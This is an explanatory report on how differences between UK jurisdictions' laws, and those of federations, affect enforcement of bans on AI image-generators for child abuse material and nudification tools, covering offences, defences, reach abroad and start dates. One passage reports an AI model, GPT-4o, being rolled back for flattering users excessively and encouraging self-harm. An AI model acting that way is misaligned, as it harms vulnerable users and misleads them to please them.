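# How differences between jurisdictions' laws affect the enforcement of restrictions on AI models

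## What AI model restrictions are and how laws come to differ

An AI model restriction is a legal rule that limits what people may do with an artificial intelligence model. Some restrictions are criminal offences, such as a ban on supplying software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Others require the companies that build the most capable models to do things such as publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to a government office. National parliaments, American and Australian states, the European Union and the nations of the United Kingdom write these rules largely on their own timetables and in their own words, but models can be sent between these jurisdictions as ordinary computer files. Some of the resulting legal differences let a supplier or user escape a restriction, while many only add to legal costs.

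### Weights, adapters and hosted services

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as settings for how much importance the model gives each part of its input. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without the developer. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. People often call them "open source" too, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers usually hold back the training code and data. Someone who only wants to run the model has little need for that code or data.

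An adapter is a small file of adjustments to an existing model's weights that changes what the model produces. Its maker doesn't have to retrain or share the whole model. Adapters take little computing power to train and little space to store, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) attributes their wide sharing to this. The paper cites a count of 221,304 files on one large sharing site, of which about 15% were flagged as targeting real individuals. It also notes that sites still moderate largely by the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures. A host may therefore not know what a file is for, which matters when an offence depends on knowledge.

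A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the company loses all of these controls over any copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that opening a model cannot be undone, whereas a developer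 can always open a closed model later.

Courts face the same limit. A judge can order a company to switch off a service or a site to delete a file, but cannot get every copy removed from every laptop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still rates deletion a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A restriction on a downloadable file therefore has to be enforced mainly before the file spreads, or else against the people who hold copies.

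### What a law can restrict

A legislature can intervene at several points between a model's development and the harm it might cause. It can forbid making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model. It can forbid certain uses. It can forbid certain pictures or text that a model produces without restricting the software itself. Or it can impose duties on developers to test, publish and report, without banning any model.

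Criminal lawyers would divide most of these restrictions into tool offences and output offences. A tool offence is making, supplying or possessing a tool, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. An output offence is creating, requesting, sharing or possessing the harmful material itself. Legislators began with output offences, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that regulation still concentrated on people who share images without consent. Relying on output offences alone is a problem because a prosecutor needs an image, the person who made it may be a customer nobody can identify, and the supplier of the software has not created any image.

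Adapters strengthen the case for tool offences. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined rewards that users of a model-sharing site offered for custom work, and found that most of the requests were for adapters. An adapter can do more harm than a single picture because strangers can keep using it to make pictures long after the first request. However, a tool offence punishes people before any harm has happened, and the same software may have ordinary uses. The offence could also cover police officers and investigators who need to examine the tool. Drafters address these problems with defences and careful definitions, which account for much of the variation between laws.

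### Why one country can have several laws

Devolution is the transfer of power from a central parliament to a regional one. McKay's *How devolution works*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, explains that in the British version a statute lists the matters reserved to Westminster and everything else is devolved. The Institute for Government's *Criminal justice and devolution* explains that the United Kingdom has three criminal justice systems because criminal justice is mostly devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland but not in Wales. Westminster remains sovereign and can legislate for all three, but by convention it does not normally do so on devolved matters without the regional legislature's consent. A new crime may therefore exist only in England and Wales until the Scottish Parliament or the Northern Ireland Assembly agrees to it or passes its own. The boundary between reserved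 and devolved matters is often unclear, according to the House of Commons Library, and laws affecting the internet can fall on both sides of it. In Northern Ireland, *Schedule 3, Reserved matters*, part of the Northern Ireland Act 1998, put internet services on the reserved list, while criminal justice passed to the Assembly in 2010. Websites can therefore be subject to the same regulations across the United Kingdom but to different criminal laws in each jurisdiction.

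In a federation, a constitution that the central legislature cannot change alone divides power between the central and state governments. American and Australian states make most of the ordinary criminal law within their borders, and each can decide on its own to ban a tool that a neighbouring state allows. The federal legislature can add offences on the subjects that the constitution gives it, and valid federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. The rules on a crime's geographical reach can also differ between federal and state law. In *Part 2.7 Geographical jurisdiction*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department warns practitioners that the federal rules differ markedly from those of the states and territories.

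### Six ways in which laws differ

Two laws against the same thing can differ in what object they define, what conduct they cover, what purpose or mental state they require, where they apply, when they take effect and who enforces them.

Laws can differ in the object they restrict, and wording that fits one technology can miss another. A law against "apps" that make fake nudes may not cover an adapter, which does nothing until somebody loads it into a model. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* avoids this problem by banning certain "things" and defining a thing to include a program, electronic information and a service. The prohibited conduct can also vary within a single statute. The Act's offence on generators of child sexual abuse images covers possession, while its offence on generators of fake intimate images covers making, adapting and supplying them, but not mere possession.

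A purpose test decides whether a tool is forbidden. The test matters a lot because many image models can produce a nude. The Scottish Government's consultation paper, *Improving protections in the justice system for women and girls*, proposes banning tools designed "solely or principally" to generate intimate images. The English offence depends instead on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was offering the tool for that use. A general image generator with a popular nude mode might fall outside the Scottish ban but within the English offence. The mental element concerns what the accused knew or intended, and who has to prove it.

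The official note *Territorial extent and application* defines an Act's extent as the legal jurisdiction where it forms part of the law. This can differ from the area where the Act has practical effect. For example, a statute that is part of English law only may still apply to what a British company does in Spain.

A law does not always take effect as soon as it passes. Ministers bring most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* into force in stages, by regulations. The offence on fake intimate image tools came into force on 29 June 2026, but in late August *Sexual offences and offenders*, the relevant part of the official text, still marked the offence on child abuse image tools as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

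Finally, laws differ in who enforces them. Police and prosecutors can put an individual on trial, a regulator may be able to fine a company, and some laws leave enforcement to a state attorney general or to victims who sue. Two places with identically worded laws will get different results if one has a funded regulator with powers over websites and the other relies on police who have no time for these cases.

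### Reaching across a border

States chiefly claim jurisdiction over crimes within their own territory. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, lists further grounds, including the offender's nationality, the victim's nationality and the crime's impact on the state's interests. Territorial jurisdiction can itself be broad. In 2010 an English appeal court upheld the convictions of two UK residents who had posted racially inflammatory material on a website with an American server. Some laws go further and apply wherever the person acted, as long as the harm occurs within the state's territory. It is unsettled how slight a connection is enough, and *International jurisdiction law* warns that if any minimal impact suffices, territorial jurisdiction makes all the other grounds redundant. Australia's federal code lets drafters choose whether an offence covers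 acts in Australia only, acts by citizens anywhere, acts by citizens and residents anywhere, or acts by anyone anywhere. One version of the last option exempts acts that are lawful where they happened.

A state can easily claim jurisdiction over someone abroad, but it usually needs the other state's help to get hold of them. That help can depend on dual criminality, the condition that the act be a crime in both places. The UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025) shows that this condition can require more than that both countries criminalise the same kind of conduct. American prosecutors accused Joseph El-Khouri, who lived in Britain, of buying inside information that came from analysts in London banks and betting on American share prices through a British broker. Both countries forbid insider dealing. The United States argued that his conduct took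 place "in" America because it affected American markets. The court held that conduct takes place where a person physically acts, which in this case was Britain. A stricter test therefore applied, which was whether British law would cover the same acts if they were done abroad and their effects were felt in Britain. It would not, so the court refused extradition.

By the same reasoning, two places could have the same ban on an AI tool and one could still fail to extradite a distributor to the other, because their bans differ in reach. According to the UK Supreme Court judgment, British courts compare the alleged conduct with domestic law rather than matching the two offences ingredient by ingredient, so differences of wording matter less than one might fear. But they use the law of "the relevant part of the United Kingdom", so a gap between Scottish and English law can also prevent extradition.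 El-Khouri's alleged conduct could have been a crime in Britain, but the financial regulator there had investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute.

Governments can reduce these problems by agreeing on common rules. Uniform law gives every jurisdiction the same text. Minimum harmonisation sets a standard that every jurisdiction must meet but may exceed, so conduct that falls below it is unlawful everywhere, though stricter jurisdictions can still differ in what else they prohibit. Neither approach guarantees enforcement. UNODC regards dual criminality and harmonised laws as essential to cooperation against cybercrime, but reports that investigations still fail because of slow exchange of digital evidence and shortages of money and trained staff.

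### Three questions and an invented case

For any set of laws, three questions separate the differences that defeat a restriction from those that merely complicate it:

1. Do the laws differ?
2. Does the difference open an exploitable gap, one that lets someone do in or from one place what another place forbids, at little cost or risk?
3. Is there evidence that anyone has used it?

The third question is needed because people don't always exploit differences between laws. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that a company facing a new rule can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a jurisdiction with laxer rules while still serving the same customers. Digital products make evasion easy because there is no cargo to seize at a port. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence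 to copyright claims, and offered the resulting service to Europeans as well. Even so, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold judge evasion relatively rare, partly because firms know that governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad.

Suppose that Ana, a developer in Alder, makes an adapter that produces fake nude pictures of real people. She uploads it to a site that Bruno runs in Birch. Carl, in Cedar, downloads it and runs it at home. Each is a national of the country where they live.

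| | Alder (Ana) | Birch (Bruno) | Cedar (Carl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Programs, files and services | Images | Images |
| Conduct | Making, adapting, supplying | Sharing | Creating, requesting, sharing |
| Test | A reasonable person would see the purpose | Intent to cause distress | No consent |
| Reach | Acts in Alder; nationals anywhere | Acts in Birch | Acts in Cedar |
| In force | Since January | For ten years | Since June |
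| Enforcer | Police | Police | Police; a regulator that can fine foreign sites |

The laws differ, but whether there is a gap depends on the developer's situation. Ana made and uploaded the file in Alder, so she has committed a crime there, and the location of Bruno's server doesn't help her. If she moved to Birch first, Alder's law would still apply to her as a national, but Birch would probably refuse to hand her over, since making a tool is no crime there. She would escape, but she would have to emigrate, which is not "little cost". A developer who already lived in Birch would not have to move.

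The real gap in enforcement is in Bruno's case. Hosting the file is lawful in Birch, and Alder's law does not apply to foreigners acting abroad. Cedar's regulator can fine him, but it may struggle to collect if he has no money or business in Cedar. He might resolve the problem with Cedar by geoblocking, which means refusing service to visitors who appear to be there.

Carl may download and keep the adapter, because Cedar has no possession offence, but he commits a crime as soon as he makes a picture without consent. It would also be a crime in Cedar for him to ask a friend in Birch to make it. The Scottish Government says the law of England and Wales includes a requesting offence to stop people from avoiding the law in this way.

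If Birch now copied Alder's law, with effect in a year, a hosted service there would have to stop when the law took effect. Bruno would also have to delete his file then, but Carl and everyone like him would keep the copies they had downloaded during that year. A delay between two countries' laws can therefore do permanent damage when a model is distributed as a file.

A jump in uploads to Bruno's site in the month Alder's law took effect would suggest displacement, the movement of an activity to another place, provider or method after a restriction. The evidence would be much stronger if a site in Alder lost the same sort of file at the same time, because the jump alone could have another cause. *Deepfakes on Demand* recorded a steep rise in deepfake models on two hosting sites in August 2024, and linked it to a better open image model released that month.

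## Child sexual abuse image-generators: one UK offence enacted three times

Making, possessing or distributing a realistic image of child sexual abuse is a crime throughout the United Kingdom, whether the image came from a camera or an AI model, but the law did not previously cover the model itself. The Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models based on the likenesses of 128 named victims.

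Parliament responded with a tool offence. The UK has three criminal justice systems, so Parliament enacted the offence three times, in section 72 for England and Wales, section 73 for Northern Ireland and section 74 for Scotland. The three sections have almost identical wording, but they rely on older definitions that differ.

### What the offence forbids

All three sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* make it a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or in helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers someone who trains an adapter on a laptop, someone who only downloads it, and someone who sells access to a hosted model without handing over a file.

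Ministers added the word "service" late, at the Lords debate of 2 March 2026 recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed it because so much AI now runs in the cloud. Ministers also reworded the core of the offence. The Northern Irish clause first tabled in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made it a crime to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply" a CSA image-generator. Read literally, adapting a CSA image-generator means altering something that already is one. The final wording clearly covers the typical offender, who starts with an ordinary model.

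To meet the purpose test, somebody must have made or adapted the tool for the forbidden use, though that use need not be its sole or main one. Merely being capable of it is not enough. A general image model with weak safeguards is therefore outside the offence, and the factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, complained in the March debate that the government had made the offence too narrow to cover most service providers. She proposed that every online service be required to assess the risk of people using it to create CSA images, report any risk within two working days and agree on remedies within 14 days. Firms outside the Online Safety Act that refused would have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Section 72 as enacted contains no such duty.

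This limit probably matters more in practice than any difference between the three texts. In all three jurisdictions, the tool offence does not cover a general model that can produce abuse images, so nobody needs to move between them to avoid it. Anyone who uses such a model to make a realistic abuse image still commits an output offence.

### Defences and internet providers

The accused must prove any defence. Someone charged with possession can show that the tool arrived unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing, supplying or offering a tool can show that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover people preventing, detecting or investigating crime anywhere in the world, members of the intelligence agencies, and people working for or assisting the communications regulator, Ofcom, in its online safety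 role.

The offence has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although the Act gives one to people in Scotland who possess a manual on child abuse. A university researcher or a company's safety team would have to qualify for the crime-prevention defence or get official permission to test.

The protection for internet providers covers anyone who offers a service over the internet, including a model-sharing site. Under certain conditions, a provider commits no offence by carrying users' traffic or keeping temporary copies of it. A host is also protected if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it, and promptly removes or blocks the file once it knows. Since sites moderate largely by the uploader's labels, a mislabelled adapter could stay online for a long time without the host breaking the law, though the uploader has no such protection.

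### Penalties and reach abroad

The maximum sentence is the same everywhere, but some of the surrounding rules differ.

| | England and Wales | Northern Ireland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the 2026 Act | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| Images covered | Photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images | Photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images | Photographs and pseudo-photographs |
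| Maximum after trial on indictment | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Maximum prison term in the lower courts | Magistrates' general limit | 6 months | 12 months |
| Prison sentence that puts the offender on the sex offenders' register | 12 months or more | 6 months or more | 12 months or more |
| Who decides when it starts | UK Secretary of State | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice | Scottish Ministers |

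An eight-month sentence would therefore put an offender on the register in Belfast but not in Manchester. A distributor seems unlikely to choose where to live on that basis. The English and Northern Irish texts also make company officers personally liable if they consent to the company's offence or connive at it. Section 74 has no matching clause, but this is probably not a gap, because the 1982 Scottish statute it amends has a general rule on offences by companies.

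Each section also adds the new crime to an existing law on sexual offences committed abroad. A British national who makes or supplies an image-generator in Spain commits the offence as if they had done it at home, whatever Spanish law says, although the police may still need Spanish help to arrest them. The Act extends this rule to companies and associations formed under the law of any part of the UK, so a British developer cannot avoid liability by emigrating or by working through a British company's foreign office. Foreign nationals working in their own countries are much harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor would have to argue that supplying a customer in Britain counts as an act in Britain.

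### Drawings, photographs and the Scottish definition

The three texts differ most in what they count as a CSA image. All three cover indecent photographs of children and pseudo-photographs, which are images that look like photographs even if a computer made them. The English and Northern Irish texts add "prohibited images", a category from the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 for obscene pornographic images of children that need not look photographic, such as drawings and cartoons. The Scottish definition in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs.

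Suppose somebody adapts a model to produce only cartoon images of child abuse. Making, possessing or supplying that tool would be an offence in Leeds once section 72 is in force, but section 74 would not apply to it in Glasgow. A tool adapted for both cartoons and realistic pictures would be illegal in both cities, so the difference helps only people whose tools are limited to non-photographic images.

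Other Scottish offences cover only part of this gap. The 2026 Act lists the Scottish image offences that someone testing an AI model might commit, including those on obscene material, extreme pornography and indecent photographs of children. The Scottish list has no equivalent of the prohibited-images offence, which the Act lists for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland. The obscenity offence mainly covers displaying, selling and distributing material, so publishing the cartoons could well be a crime in Scotland, but keeping them privately generally would not be. The extreme pornography offence requires a realistic depiction, which would exclude most drawings. Both offences concern the pictures, and neither easily fits a model that has not yet produced any.

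The difference in the tool offence seems to follow from this older difference in the output offences. It would be odd for Scotland to imprison people for possessing software whose output they could lawfully keep at home. When legislatures define a forbidden tool by its illegal output, their tool offences will differ wherever their output offences do, even if they copy the rest of the offence exactly.

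Government descriptions of the law obscured this. The factsheet says the offence applies in all three jurisdictions and gives a single definition that includes prohibited images, but that definition is wrong for Scotland.

The provisions on offences abroad apply only to acts outside the United Kingdom, so they don't cover acts in Scotland. An English developer who made the cartoon tool in Spain would commit an offence under English law, but one who made it in Glasgow would not, as long as everything happened in Scotland. If the developer then sold it to someone in Leeds, the buyer would be guilty of possession there, and an English court might treat the sale as happening partly in England.

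The gap is therefore open mainly to a person who works in Scotland and has no customers elsewhere in the UK. Such a person could exploit it at no cost, but the gap is small and there is no evidence that anyone has used it. It also matters less as AI-generated material becomes more realistic, because realistic material is illegal everywhere in the UK. The factsheet reports that the material had become significantly more realistic, and that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies about 13 the year before.

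### Manuals and the people who run abuse sites

The Act also covers written instructions. Since 2015, England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had an offence of possessing advice or guidance on abusing children sexually, but it did not cover advice on making pseudo-photographs, which include most AI images. Scotland had no equivalent offence. Section 75 extends the 2015 offence to advice on creating CSA images, and section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

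The versions set different age limits for sexual offences against a person. The English and Northern Irish definitions generally cover victims under 16, while the Scottish one covers many offences against victims under 18. A guide to abusing 17-year-olds could therefore be legal to possess in England but illegal in Scotland. This difference has little effect on AI images, because the laws on indecent photographs protect everyone under 18 in all three jurisdictions.

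Non-photographic images cause the same problem here as in the tool offence. Section 75 covers advice on creating a prohibited image anywhere, but Scotland's section 76 does not mention prohibited images. The Scottish Government had said in the Scottish Parliament's *Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2025) that the new offence would include them. Unlike section 75, section 76 lists the image-generator offence itself among its crimes, so it plainly covers a guide to building such a tool. In England a prosecutor would probably have to treat the guide as advice on making indecent pseudo-photographs, which should work in most cases.

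Parliament wrote one offence for the whole UK, instead of three, for people who run abuse sites. Section 77 applies to anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service, or helps people share content on it, intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. The offence depends on a schedule of underlying crimes with separate parts for Scotland and Northern Ireland, so some differences between the jurisdictions remain.

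Section 78 extends the offence to conduct abroad. A UK national or a UK company can commit it anywhere, regardless of local law. A foreign citizen who habitually lives in the UK commits it abroad only if the conduct is also a crime where it takes place. This dual criminality condition also applies to someone who had no such link to the UK at the time but has become a national or resident by the time of the prosecution. Section 78 does not cover acts abroad by a foreigner who never acquires a link.

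Suppose a Briton and a Canadian who both live in Leeds moderate the same site while staying in a country that permits wholly synthetic abuse images, as the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime allows its members to do. If the site carries only such images, the Canadian may escape liability but the Briton will not. However, the court presumes that the conduct was a crime abroad unless the defendant serves a notice disputing this and giving reasons. Only then must the prosecution prove the foreign law, and the foreign offence need not have the same name. The UK can make this assessment alone, whereas extradition requires another state's agreement.

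### How the offence came to cover the whole UK

When the government introduced the Bill in February 2025, its image-generator offence covered only England and Wales. On 3 November, two ministers announced equivalent clauses for Scotland and Northern Ireland, which the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice had requested (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2025). Later that month, Lord Hanson told the Lords that the aim was a "unified approach" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

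Criminal law is devolved in Scotland, so the change called for the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Scottish Government asks for consent by lodging a legislative consent memorandum, which sets out the relevant clauses and recommends a decision. The memorandum of 19 December 2025 was the fourth for this Bill, because Westminster kept adding provisions on devolved matters. It recommended consent to the image-generator clause on the grounds that offenders were increasingly using generative AI, that Police Scotland and online safety campaigners had raised concerns, and that Scotland would show "alignment with UK legislation".

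The memorandum gave no example of an offender using the border to make or keep such a tool. It did argue in general terms that criminals would exploit any perceived gap between the nations, but that argument concerned separate court orders against adults who draw children into crime. The case for a common law on image-generators was precautionary. That seems reasonable, since the offence did not yet exist anywhere in the UK and so there was no restriction to escape.

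Scottish officials discussed the clauses with the police and the prosecution service, and the two governments adjusted the amendments to suit Scots law. This may explain the narrower definition of a CSA image, though the memorandum does not discuss it. By 2 March 2026 Northern Ireland had consented and the UK government was still seeking Scotland's consent. The Act became law on 29 April with all three versions. Its separate offence on nudification tools, in section 99, started in England and Wales first.

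### One testing defence for three jurisdictions

To find out whether a model can produce abuse images, a developer may have to try to make it do so, and a successful test can be a crime. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk, and so could not check whether their safeguards worked. The original Bill contained a power to authorise tests only for child abuse material. In November 2025 ministers replaced it with a broader power, now section 111, that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

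Section 111 protects no one until the Secretary of State has made regulations and then authorised particular people or companies. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, under the procedure named in the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make it a crime to breach the conditions. Kidron objected that the scheme permits companies to test their models without obliging them to.

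The defence works better across borders than the definition of a CSA image. One set of regulations can provide defences to the listed crimes in all three jurisdictions, including all three image-generator offences. The Secretary of State must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on devolved matters, but does not need their agreement. Without a shared defence, a company with authorised testers in London could expose its staff in Edinburgh to prosecution by sending them a test file. This difference would burden people trying to comply with the law without stopping offenders.

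### Three starting dates and no prosecutions

The power to create the testing defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but sections 72 to 78 were still not in force in late August. Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force, including its child abduction and pornography offences, as Powell reported in November in *MOJ circular*, a notice for child-protection professionals. The image-generator offences do not appear to be in force, and no prosecution under them has been reported. Nobody can be prosecuted under them for conduct before the relevant section takes effect.

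Until the new offences start, people who only sell adapted models remain hard to charge. Meanwhile, the IWF found more AI-generated child abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

The start dates could also differ, because the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a separate authority set the date in each jurisdiction. If the offence took effect in January in England and Wales but in June in Scotland, someone in Scotland could go on making and supplying these tools for five more months. The ban on possession would limit the lasting damage, because anyone in Scotland who still had a copy once section 74 took effect would be committing an offence. The police would still have to find the copy to prove it.

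## Nudification tools in the United Kingdom: banned in England and Wales first

Nudification tools turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images. Parliament banned them in the same Act as generators of child abuse images, but it wrote the child abuse offence for all three UK jurisdictions and the nudification offence only for England and Wales. The nudification ban took effect on 29 June 2026. In early December, Scotland was still considering a narrower ban, and Northern Ireland was planning offences that cover the images but not the tools.

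Hanson and Levitt announced the clause to the Lords late in the bill's passage, on 23 February 2026, in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, and said that it would apply only to England and Wales. Three days later the Scottish magazine *Holyrood* reported that the Scottish Government had opened its own consultation (Wilson (2026), in *Scottish Government proposes criminalising intimate deepfake creation*). However, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* labels the section "U.K.", probably because the section also amends the rules on the sex offenders' register, which operates throughout the UK.

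### What the English offence covers

Section 99 of the 2026 Act adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A purported intimate image is roughly a fake that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for the child abuse tools.

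The prosecution has to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. It does not have to prove what the supplier privately intended. The Act doesn't list the circumstances, but the product's name, its advertising and what its customers mostly do with it would all seem relevant. Forbidding nudes in the terms of service would not help the supplier much if they advertised them everywhere else on the site.

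The enacted offence is broader than the ban ministers first described. In January the technology minister Kanishka Narayan promised a ban on tools "designed to create" non-consensual images (Narayan (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*). The offence does not depend on what a tool was designed to do, and the prosecution does not have to prove lack of consent. Hanson and Levitt confirmed that it covers intimate image generators whether or not the people pictured have agreed.

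The accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. The offence covers even a company that sells adults a service for making fake nudes of themselves, so the company would need to show, for example, that it checked that each customer was the person in the photograph. The word "all" makes the defence hard to prove, because skipping one sensible precaution could defeat it.

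The defence also seems to favour companies that host a model over people who publish an adapter, because hosts can check faces and refuse requests, while publishers lose control of the adapter. If "reasonable" means reasonable for that kind of supplier, publishers might argue that they could have done nothing more, but a court could reply that the reasonable step was not to publish.

Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence. Hanson and Levitt explained that the ban targets the people who design, supply and profit from the tools rather than those who use them. Someone who downloaded a tool before the ban may therefore keep it, and someone who downloads one now from a foreign site does not break the ban by doing so. But a person who trains a nudification adapter at home commits the offence of making it, even if they never share it, and giving a copy to a friend would count as supplying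 it. To prove either offence, police who find a tool on someone's laptop need evidence that the person made or supplied it.

Otherwise, prosecutors need an image. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of another adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. These offences are fairly minor procedurally, since only a magistrates' court can try them, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

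### Scotland's proposal

Scotland already has an offence of disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an intimate image, including a deepfake. The police recorded 770 intimate image offences of all kinds in 2024–25, according to the Scottish Government. The offence does not cover making an image without sharing it or threatening to share it. The offender must also intend to cause fear, alarm or distress, or be reckless about causing it. The Law Society of Scotland complains that this leaves out people who share images for their own gratification, though some of them would presumably count as reckless.

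The Scottish Government proposed three new offences: creating an intimate image without consent, requesting one, and making or supplying the tools. The tool offence would cover "digital tools and services designed solely or principally to generate intimate images and videos". As in England, it would include tools for consensual images. The consultation page, *Protections in the justice system for women and girls*, left the defences and safeguards for later, so it is unclear whether Scotland would copy the "all reasonable steps" defence.

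The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scotland's courtroom lawyers, began its *Response to Scottish Government’s Consultation* with a general warning against "cross-border solutions to issues that arise differently in Scots law". It opposed a separate offence of spiking drinks because Scots common law already makes spiking a crime and can adapt to new methods. It was also unconvinced by an English-style offence of non-fatal strangulation. In Scotland strangulation is assault, consent is no defence, and the High Court can impose a life sentence even if there is no injury.

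Even so, the Faculty supported all three intimate image proposals. It tested whether a new offence would fill a genuine gap in the law, and found such a gap here. This also seems right to me as a general principle.

Existing law can cover the same conduct in one jurisdiction but not in another, so copying another jurisdiction's new law makes sense only where the same gap exists.

The Faculty asked how a court would distinguish a tool designed "principally" for intimate images from one commonly used for them, and warned that a vague threshold could catch developers of legitimate software. But it regarded the "solely or principally" test as critical to protecting freedom of expression, provided that courts apply it rigorously and the offence has suitable defences.

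The consultation closed on 31 August 2026, and the government does not appear to have introduced a bill since. On 30 October the Scottish Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee opened a short inquiry into whether existing laws on AI-generated intimate images are adequate (Scottish Legal News' *Criminal Justice Committee launches inquiry into deepfakes*). In late November the Law Society told the committee that Scots law still did not cover creating or commissioning the images, and asked for "technology-neutral" wording that would still apply to new software (Scottish Legal News' *Law Society backs ‘future-proofed’ law against deepfake pornography*).

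### Northern Ireland's search for a bill

Northern Ireland started earlier but has had trouble finding a bill in which to include its offences. The Department of Justice told the Assembly's justice committee in a letter of 19 June 2025 that the minister, Naomi Long, would add the offences to the Justice Bill by amendment (*Legislative provision for deepfake offences*). Long later told the Assembly that no legislation governed sexually explicit deepfakes of adults, and that she aimed to have the offence completed in March (Kildare Nationalist's *Sexualised deepfakes created ‘every day’ in Northern Ireland, Assembly told*).

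By May she had turned to a different bill, the Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill. The committee's chair, Paul Frew, replied that the amendment might not fall within that bill's scope, as it must (Northern Ireland Assembly Committee for Justice's *Deepfake Amendment* (2026)). The Sentencing Bill creates some crimes, but the committee thought they were there to support its sentencing rules, and a free-standing deepfake offence might have no such connection. The Speaker decides whether an amendment is within scope, and Frew pointed out that ministers' amendments have failed this test before. He added that the committee might get more time to examine the offences than a late amendment to the Justice Bill would have allowed.

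In late August Bailie reported that the minister still planned to use the Sentencing Bill. On 12 October the local news site 4ni still described that bill as a future reform (*Justice Minister Issues Call To Action On Hate Crime* (2026)). There is no sign that the Speaker has ruled on the amendment or that the Assembly has voted on it.

If the amendment passes, it will probably not cover the tools. Bailie lists the conduct that the Department of Justice consulted on: creating, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. The list does not include making or supplying the software. Assembly members knew about the English ban. In January, Cara Hunter of the SDLP, a nationalist party, urged Northern Ireland to follow Westminster's new laws, which were to include a ban on the apps (SDLP's *Hunter* (2026)). The department could still add a tool offence to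 its draft, though the Speaker would then have to consider whether that offence also fits in a bill about sentencing.

The position in early December 2026, counting only offences aimed specifically at intimate images of adults, was as follows.

| | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying a tool | Crime since 29 June 2026 | Proposed, if "solely or principally" designed for the purpose | Not in the plan |
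| Possessing a tool | No offence | Not in the proposal | Not in the plan |
| Creating a fake image without consent | Crime | Proposed | Planned |
| Requesting one | Crime | Proposed | Planned |
| Sharing one | Crime | Crime if the sharer intends, or is reckless about, fear, alarm or distress | Planned |

### Two tools under three laws

The two purpose tests give the same result for an app that only turns photographs of clothed people into nude images of them. In England, any reasonable person would see what the app is for, and the supplier could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps if it accepts photographs of anybody. The proposed Scottish offence would apply just as easily, because the app's developer designed it solely to make intimate images.

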